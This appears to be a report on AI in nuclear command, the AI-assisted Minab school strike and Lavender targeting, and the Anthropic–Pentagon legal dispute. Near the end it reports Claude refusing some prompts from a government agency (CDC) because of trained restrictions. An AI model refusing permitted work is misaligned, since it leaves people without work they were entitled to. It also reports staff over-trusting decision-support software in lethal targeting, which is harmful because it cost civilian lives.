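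Shanahan points out that the joint paper does not mention AI. The State Department put nearly the same sentence in an early draft of a political declaration on military AI, but the final version omitted it and every other reference to nuclear weapons. The sentence returned in 2024 in a document from a summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. The three governments and Pakistan endorsed that document.

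President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This promise is narrower than the joint paper because it covers only the decision, not the information it is based on. A year later, China added in a white paper on arms control that humans must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and keep the relevant weapons under control.

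In section 1638 of the American defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether in how the weapons work, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision. The section covers how the president's orders reach the weapons and are carried out, but does not mention how information from sensors reaches the president. Congress has taken up the subject again in its defence bill for 2027.

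In a May 2026 report for that year's NPT conference, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. This appears broader than the 2022 promise, which covered only "critical" actions. But no person can review every calculation that turns a satellite signal into a warning, so officials must still choose which steps need a human.

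The newest commitment is also the least clear. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling CNBC after the meeting that the two had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions.

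Bessent first said that under the agreement, humans should take part in "any military decisions" made by "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone strike on one vehicle might fall under the first version but not the second. A nuclear launch falls under both, but a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

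*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that the agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026). That phrase is consistent with what Bessent said, but it does not mention military decisions. Biden and Xi's sentence is therefore still the firmer commitment on nuclear weapons, although it is not legally binding.

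Russia has mostly taken a separate approach from other states. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control of weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they had no clear legal definition. In October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official Russian position on AI and nuclear weapons. Russia partly clarified its position in its report for the 2026 NPT conference, stating that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders.

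Russia could probably also promise that humans decide under Perimeter, since duty officers would still have to issue the order. But that would not necessarily mean that elected or even senior leaders would make the decision once a war had begun.

| Commitment | Warning and advice | Decision to use | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | "Critical" actions | Yes | "Critical" actions |
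| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| US defence act for 2025 | Not mentioned | Assumes that the president decides | Yes, and the validation of messages |
| US report, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russian report, 2026 | Not specified | Human judgment "decisive" | Not specified |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Not mentioned | A human "involved" in major actions | Not mentioned |

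### What a human in the loop leaves open

In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls the principle necessary but "insufficient", because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or means of holding anyone accountable. The nuclear powers also have not held sustained talks on how each would put the principle into practice.

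Su and colleagues find that no government has fully specified which actions count as "critical". Turning the launch key plainly does, but it is less clear whether setting the confidence level at which software reports an attack does too. An engineer who sets that level too low could cause more false alarms than any duty officer. Russia therefore has a point that the terms are vague, but it has used the vagueness as a reason to reject them rather than to define them.

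Human control also means less when people have no time to exercise it. In May 2025, during its conflict with Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance. One target was the Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters that control Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody can properly question an assessment in that time. Su and colleagues think such pressure gives Pakistan a strong incentive to add more AI.

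A short promise still has some value. Read literally, it rules out the automatic mode that Soviet officials once discussed for Perimeter. Officers and legislators can also cite it against a proposal to remove people from the launch sequence. But hardly any leader wants to give up the launch decision, so governments could make the promise without changing much.

### Turning the promise into something testable

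The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* offers the clearest minimum test, in which decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment and be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence. To check both in an exercise, staff could give a commander an assessment with a planted error and see whether the commander learned where it came from and had time to question it.

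Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 United Nations report on the abilities that states think a human operator of an autonomous weapon needs. Operators should be able to understand the weapon and its surroundings, exercise judgment, limit the targets, duration and scale of an attack, change the mission and switch the system off. Most of these abilities could apply to nuclear command. Operators would have to be able to switch the system off before launch, because nobody can recall a nuclear missile.

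Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. He would start with a commitment by the major nuclear powers, ideally binding, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for security agreements that turn this broad principle into operational safeguards. A firebreak is easier to define than "meaningful control" because engineers can test whether a message from one system can trigger an action in another, but it would not protect against a false warning that a human believes.

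A different proposal in War on the Rocks would have states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. This limit would cover every cause of an accident, whether or not a human was in the loop, but such a small probability is hard to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 warnings, testers would need about 30,000 realistic warnings in a row without a failure. They would have to simulate nearly all of them, and nobody would know how closely the simulations resembled a real crisis.

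The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, prefers fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to protect nuclear systems from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Past reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as its designers intended, that human judgment remained central, and that engineers could test a technology adequately before using it. The organisation argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions, and that every nuclear-armed state needs new reviews that account for AI.

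This is probably the most practical proposal, because reviewers can examine habits and procedures as well as software, and a government can order a review without waiting for its rivals. Reviews would have to happen more often than in the past, because a supplier may replace a model within months. Reviewers would also need access to the ordinary intelligence and targeting tools that Shanahan worries about.

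### Could AI give a president more time?

AI could also make nuclear command safer. Su and colleagues note that software can process large amounts of sensor data much faster than people, which could reveal an attack earlier and give leaders more time to respond. The launch timeline above assumes that assessing a launch and reaching the president takes five minutes. If AI cut that to three, a president facing a missile from a nearby submarine would have five minutes to decide instead of three.

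Better software might also improve the advice a president receives. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a decision-support tool could estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of alternative strikes more carefully than a president can today. It accepts that hours or days with experienced advisers would be better, but a president may have only minutes. The comparison is fair, because a president choosing from a short list of old plans already relies on other people's calculations. A tool that quickly showed how many people a smaller strike would spare could save lives.

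The benefit depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Cotton spoke of accelerating decisions, and an organisation that values speed may use a quicker assessment to launch sooner instead of thinking for longer. A rule requiring staff to spend the saved minutes checking the warning by a separate method could prevent some of this.

AI might reduce false alarms, but this is hard to prove. A model trained on many examples of difficult lighting might have avoided the Soviet satellite error of 1983. But Petrov also relied on his sense of what a real first strike would look like, which a model given only satellite images would lack. Such a model would also be hard to test, because every alarm of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false. Software that never reported an attack would therefore have a perfect record, even though it would be useless. Engineers can usually reduce false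 alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but this raises the risk of missing a real attack.

Using AI for maintenance and warhead safety is easier to defend, because technicians can inspect a part that software has flagged and usually have days to do it. Shanahan, who is cautious about AI in nuclear decisions, expects it to be highly valuable for weapon safety and security.

### Would an automatic threat be more believable?

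A government might also see an advantage in breaking the promise publicly. A nuclear-armed country may assume that an enemy's threats are bluffs, because carrying them out could be suicidal. A leader who handed the decision to a machine could no longer back down so easily. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

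To test the idea, researchers asked two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament to read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants then read one of two versions of an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one, Russia kept human control of the launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically once early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order.

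The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants, and about half of them saw each explicit threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and left out a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament answered a shorter version and saw both explicit threats in random order.

| Effect of automating the explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
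|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.56 points) |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent for the human-controlled one. Members of Parliament put the chance of a Russian strike at about 39 per cent in both cases, but were less willing to defy the automated threat, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

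The difference between explicit and vague threats was more consistent. In the first study, 35 per cent of people thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Members of Parliament showed the same pattern, but less strongly. A leader could therefore get much of the benefit by making the threat explicit, without handing any control to a machine.

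The parliamentary result also fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable, because the members did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain of their estimates for a machine, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. With 117 respondents and a small effect, the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

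Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, nevertheless warn that states may be tempted to build such systems for coercion. The temptation is real, but the experiments overstate it because respondents knew that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of that, and its leader would have to accept that a faulty radar could start a nuclear war. Soviet leaders had strong reasons to want a believable deterrent, but they did not adopt the automatic mode.

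### Who could check the promise?

A government trying to prove that its launch system was not automatic would have much the same difficulty. Inspectors under earlier arms control treaties could measure physical things. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of inspectors who measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement exists for software. A government could show inspectors one program and run another, and even an honest government would not want a rival to study its nuclear command system for weaknesses. Researchers are learning to interpret how AI models work internally, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think these methods can yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

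Checks inside a country are more realistic, at least in a democracy. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, has already examined the Pentagon's project to connect its forces and recommended a framework to guide investment and measure progress. Auditors with the right clearances could also ask which nuclear warnings and plans depend on AI, and who tested the software. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2025) argues for writing oversight of AI in nuclear command into law. This would make it harder for officials to refuse such questions or for a new president to abandon the policy quietly.

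A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned in 2023 that AI might threaten a country's retaliatory forces and make an enemy's first use of nuclear weapons more likely. The committee could discuss that risk in public, but it could not confirm from public evidence how a submarine's crew receives or checks information. Most voters will always depend on a few people with security clearances to examine such details, as Americans did on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Chinese and Russian citizens have no independent legislature to examine them on their behalf.

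Governments could still give each other partial evidence without opening their software to inspection. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear powers start by identifying the features of AI systems they find destabilising, and set goals they can reach soon. The United States and China could publish the same statement of what they agreed in Shenzhen, and say whether it covers the warnings a leader receives or only the order the leader gives.

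## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

The errors that AI might cause in nuclear command are still mostly hypothetical, but American forces already use AI to help choose targets for conventional weapons. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Within two weeks, American investigators preliminarily concluded that American forces had fired the missiles and had relied on a record that still described the school as part of the compound.

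Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The Minab prosecutor's count is the most detailed. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives it as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the dead pupils, 73 were boys, though most reports call it a girls' school. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put the toll at 165 or more, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put it at 175 or more. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. The prosecutor's figure is probably the best, because it is itemised and an Iranian official had little reason to understate it.

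Some basic facts are still uncertain. Most accounts mention two missiles, but the Associated Press could not establish the number in a reconstruction that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published in July. The AP also found no complete list of the dead, although the research group Airwars had spent months gathering names and ages from public sources.

### From database entry to approved target

A fixed site such as a naval base normally becomes an American target in five steps:

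1. Analysts record the site's location and function in a central database. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, maintains it.
2. Staff at a regional command use the entry to propose the site as a target and choose where to aim.
3. Analysts check that the intelligence is sound and current.
4. Lawyers and other staff compare the target with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and a list of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. They also estimate how many civilians an attack would kill.
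5. A commander approves the target, and planners assign a weapon to it.

The targeting error in Minab began about a decade before the war. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, but nobody updated the database entry.

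Several people could have corrected the site's entry in the database that planners used for targets. In a July letter to the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2026), 25 senators summarised press reports that an analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a software tool that was not connected to the database. Analysts looked at the site several more times in later years without updating the entry.

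Shortly before the war, the system also contained warnings that the intelligence on some targets was old. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) recounts that, according to two of CNN's sources, senior commanders ignored these warnings out of "expediency" because they did not want to delay the target lists. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then generated coordinates from the old data.

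The later checks were much less independent than they look on paper, because they relied on the first analyst's entry. A lawyer who searches the list of protected places for a site recorded as a naval base will find no conflict, and an estimate of civilian deaths will be low if it assumes that the buildings hold sailors. Only someone who looked at a recent picture, or asked when anyone had last looked at one, would have found the mistake.

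Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the case was "more complex than the average strike" because the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The satellite images contradict his description of the location. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes one from December 2025 that shows a wall around the school and people in front of the building. A base next door could still complicate a planner's choices, but it did not make the school part of the target.

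### What Maven does, and what it did here

The Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and the positions of forces on a shared map. AI models mark possible targets, and staff can use the same software to review a target, pass it on for approval and match it with a weapon. It is therefore a decision-support system, in which people formally make the choices.

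According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Maven helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. They had hit 13,000 by the end of the first month, or about 430 a day.

The best evidence on Maven's part in the Minab strike is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises its findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. A Chinese-language summary, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or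 for finding gaps in the intelligence.

Staff seem to have treated the lack of an alert as confirmation that the data was good. The reported fault is not that an AI model mislabelled a picture of a school as a barracks. The staff's apparent mistake differs from ordinary automation bias because they may have credited the machine with a check it never made. Such a mistake is harder to notice because there is no output to question.

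This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If commanders bypassed warnings that the data was old, staff did not need Maven to find that out. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in the intelligence database but Maven did not display them, or if some officers saw the warnings and others relied on Maven. Whether officers saw the warnings matters for assigning blame, because a commander who dismissed one took a known risk, while an officer who never saw one may have had poor software or training.

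Nobody has publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, raised its priority or displayed an entry that a person had already selected. It is also unclear who approved the strike and how long they spent on it.

### Old data or too much speed

Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March attributed the strike to a human error common in wartime. Former officials have since told O'Connor that AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed, although people may have been unable to keep up with them. This defence of the software has some force, because people created the entry, failed to connect two databases and did not act on the 2019 note. Planners working entirely on paper could have made the same mistake, and the Vincennes crew made theirs without modern AI.

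But the claim that humans could not keep up is also the main argument against how the military used the software. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a proposed target is legitimate, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software combines so much of the intelligence. Striking more targets also makes once-rare errors more numerous. If one database entry in 1,000 were dangerously out of date and nobody caught it, a campaign against 50 targets would probably hit no wrong sites, while one against 13,000 would hit about 13.

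Speed alone is a poor excuse for the opening day, however, because the school was a fixed site and, according to the senators' letter, the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Suppose an analyst needed half an hour to compare each target with a recent image. Checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 25 analysts working ten-hour days could finish in two days. If a proper review took four hours, the same team would need 16 days, which still fits within several weeks. At 430 targets a day, though, the four-hour review would need more than 170 analysts. On these assumptions, a modest team could have checked the first list carefully, but keeping up that standard for a month would have required many more analysts or fewer strikes.

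Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses and advised the government on civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing procedures can make such errors faster. His view fits the evidence better than either side's. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". One such feature could compare old and new images, flag a football pitch where the database lists a naval building, and hold back the target until an analyst had looked at it.

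### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The clearest public figure for how long a reviewer spends on a target is about 20 seconds, reported by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender, a system that rated Palestinians in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The 20-second figure comes from one of these officers, who used the time mostly to confirm that the target was a man, even though the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

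The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check what they said. But the two accounts do not entirely conflict, because the habits the officers described could have differed from the rules the military cited.

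At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. Twenty seconds is enough to spot an obvious mismatch on the screen, but not to find out whether a file is ten years old. The comparison with Minab has limits, since Lavender rated individuals and the school was a building in a facilities database. The review time for the Minab target is not public, so there is no way to tell whether the American approval involved more judgment than the approvals Abraham described.

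### The finding in March and the investigation

Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the Chinese summary. President Trump still blamed Iran in early March, although video showed a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would publish a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The next day the New York Times revealed the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of armed conflict requires even when an attacker does not intend to harm civilians.

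On 13 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal command investigation under a general from outside Central Command. According to Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School*, a commander starts such an investigation by appointing an officer and setting the questions. The officer gathers documents and statements, makes findings and may recommend discipline, payments to victims or changes in procedure. The process is administrative, so evidence of a crime has to go to separate military investigators.

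Choosing an outside general made the inquiry more independent, but Cooper had ordered it and his command received the result. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. An official told CNN that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers, according to KEYT. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* recounts a July CNN report that the military had also delayed the intelligence review that usually follows such a strike. If the inquiry needed more time because of years of intelligence failures, the Pentagon should have ordered that review among its first steps.

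Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper in May that the United States had not taken responsibility after 80 days. He pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted initial responsibility for earlier mistaken strikes before completing its investigations. Rachel VanLandingham, a former legal adviser at Central Command, likewise told the BBC that the silence "strikingly departs from the standard response", according to The Jerusalem Post. Trump said in June that "Mistakes are made", but late that month he also said he had seen nothing to persuade him that the United States had carried out the attack.

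### Letters, travel money and staff cuts

Six Democratic senators asked the Pentagon in March how and why the strike had happened. Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* reports that 120 Democrats in Congress also wrote to Hegseth that month, with questions that included the role of AI, and that senators feared the administration would classify the findings. In July, 25 senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand requested the complete investigation, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to prevent a repetition and a briefing, with a deadline of 20 July. The deadline passed without publication, and there is no penalty for ignoring a letter from members of the minority party.

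The Senate Armed Services Committee's annual defence bill, filed in June, would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he handed over unredacted investigations into civilian harm, including the one on Minab, according to WOKV. This was a more serious step than a letter, especially because Republicans controlled the committee. But the provision could not bind Hegseth until it became law, and Congress was still working on the bill in early December. Even then, losing some travel money might not persuade a secretary to hand over a report he expects to damage the administration.

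In September Thomas Massie, a Republican, filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth, noting that the strike came after Hegseth had moved to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements. Just Security describes large cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, at the Pentagon's specialist centre and in the regional commands. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had systematically failed to carry out its own policy on civilian harm, according to ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026).

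These cuts probably made the mistake less likely to be caught, because they removed staff whose job was to ask about schools and hospitals near a target. But they cannot explain why the entry was wrong, since it had been out of date under several administrations, including years when the staff was larger.

### Past the election

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also reported in September, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because the school was clearly identifiable and the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said the report was not credible. The mission's argument about the database is strong if commanders knew their data was old and fired anyway, but weaker if the 2019 note never reached anyone who chose targets. Only American records can show which happened.

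On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although the report had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon did not publicly confirm this, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026). Gillibrand called the delay "cowardly". If Bloomberg was right, officials kept the findings from voters who could have acted on them in the election.

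O'Connor wrote on 26 November, after the midterm elections, that the Pentagon had yet to release its findings. At the start of December, the public account still rested on leaks, satellite images and Iranian records. By contrast, the Pentagon published its inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown the same year it happened. The Democrats' midterm victory may help get the report published, because a Democratic-majority committee could subpoena it in the new Congress.

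### What an outside body would need

The finished report might not be enough to assign responsibility. A study of more than 200 American military investigations into civilian harm, cited in the Just Security article, found that investigators often relied on flawed or outdated military records and rarely interviewed survivors or visited the site. An outside body, such as a congressional inquiry, would need the original records to check the general's conclusions.

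| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Every change to the database entry, with names and dates | Who last confirmed the site as military, and on what evidence |
| The 2019 note and a log of who opened it | Whether anyone choosing targets saw it |
| Warnings about old data, and who dismissed them | Whether a commander knew of the risk |
| Maven's software version, settings and display for this target | Whether it proposed the site, and whether it showed an alert |
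| Palantir's contract and the military's training materials | Whether staff had good reason to expect such alerts |
| Approvals, with times and the number of targets in each batch | Who decided, and how long they had |
| The legal review and estimate of civilian deaths | Whether anyone considered that civilians might be there |
| The missiles' coordinates and images of the damage | How many missiles hit, and whether they hit where planners aimed |
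| The report submitted in April and all later versions | Whether senior officials changed the findings |

The approval times may reveal the most. An officer who approved 200 targets in an hour had an average of 18 seconds for each, and may deserve less blame than whoever set the pace.

Maven's display would be the hardest record to recover. Fogarty could compare the Vincennes crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship. An investigator of the Minab strike would need a similar record, including the data Maven had received by that morning and the software version that processed it. Running today's version on today's data could produce a different result. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has publicly confirmed that it kept the version and data from 28 February.

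The military has legitimate reasons to protect some of this material, since it could reveal intelligence sources or how to deceive the software. Those reasons justify redactions in a public version, but they are weak grounds for withholding it from members of Congress with security clearances. American files may show why planners thought the school was a naval base, but an outside body should also hear from survivors and use independent records such as Airwars' list of names, because people in Minab know how many children were inside.

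## Anthropic against the Pentagon: who sets limits on military AI

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic sued, and two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether Hegseth could lawfully label the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

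### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the two cases, gives the fullest public account of the negotiations. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

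In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" terms. The requirement came in a section headed as a move from "Utopian Idealism" to "Hard-Nosed Realism".

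Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He objected to surveillance partly because AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

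On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei in person that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable". He also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the second implied that the government needed a product the first treated as too dangerous to use.

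Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump issued his order at 3.47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon could keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing that "we are very close here".

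### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
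| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, by 2–1, 25 September |

Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael completed after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. In it he argued that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they were still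 discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model.

Lin's ruling dealt with the punishment of Anthropic and did not settle how the military may use AI or whether the company's limits were sensible. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and the March injunction had not required it to keep using Claude.

The other case went better for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage military procurement "during an active military conflict". Judge Gregory Katsas then held in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that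 the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", in a list that begins with sabotage, should cover only deceptive and subversive acts. She said the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

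The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. They are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. This is partly because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which went well beyond what the Pentagon needed to stop using Claude itself. But on the designation, both courts considered Michael's memorandum and drew opposite conclusions about his motives.

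Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against Lin's August ruling too.

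### What a supplier controls

Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The evidence in the Northern District of California case did not support this. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To update Claude, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The government later backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

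Katsas relied on a slower kind of influence, the restrictions that Anthropic trains into each version of Claude. These had stopped Claude from carrying out government users' requests more than once. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped resolve the problem. The Pentagon could avoid new restrictions by keeping an old version, but Katsas replied that it could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

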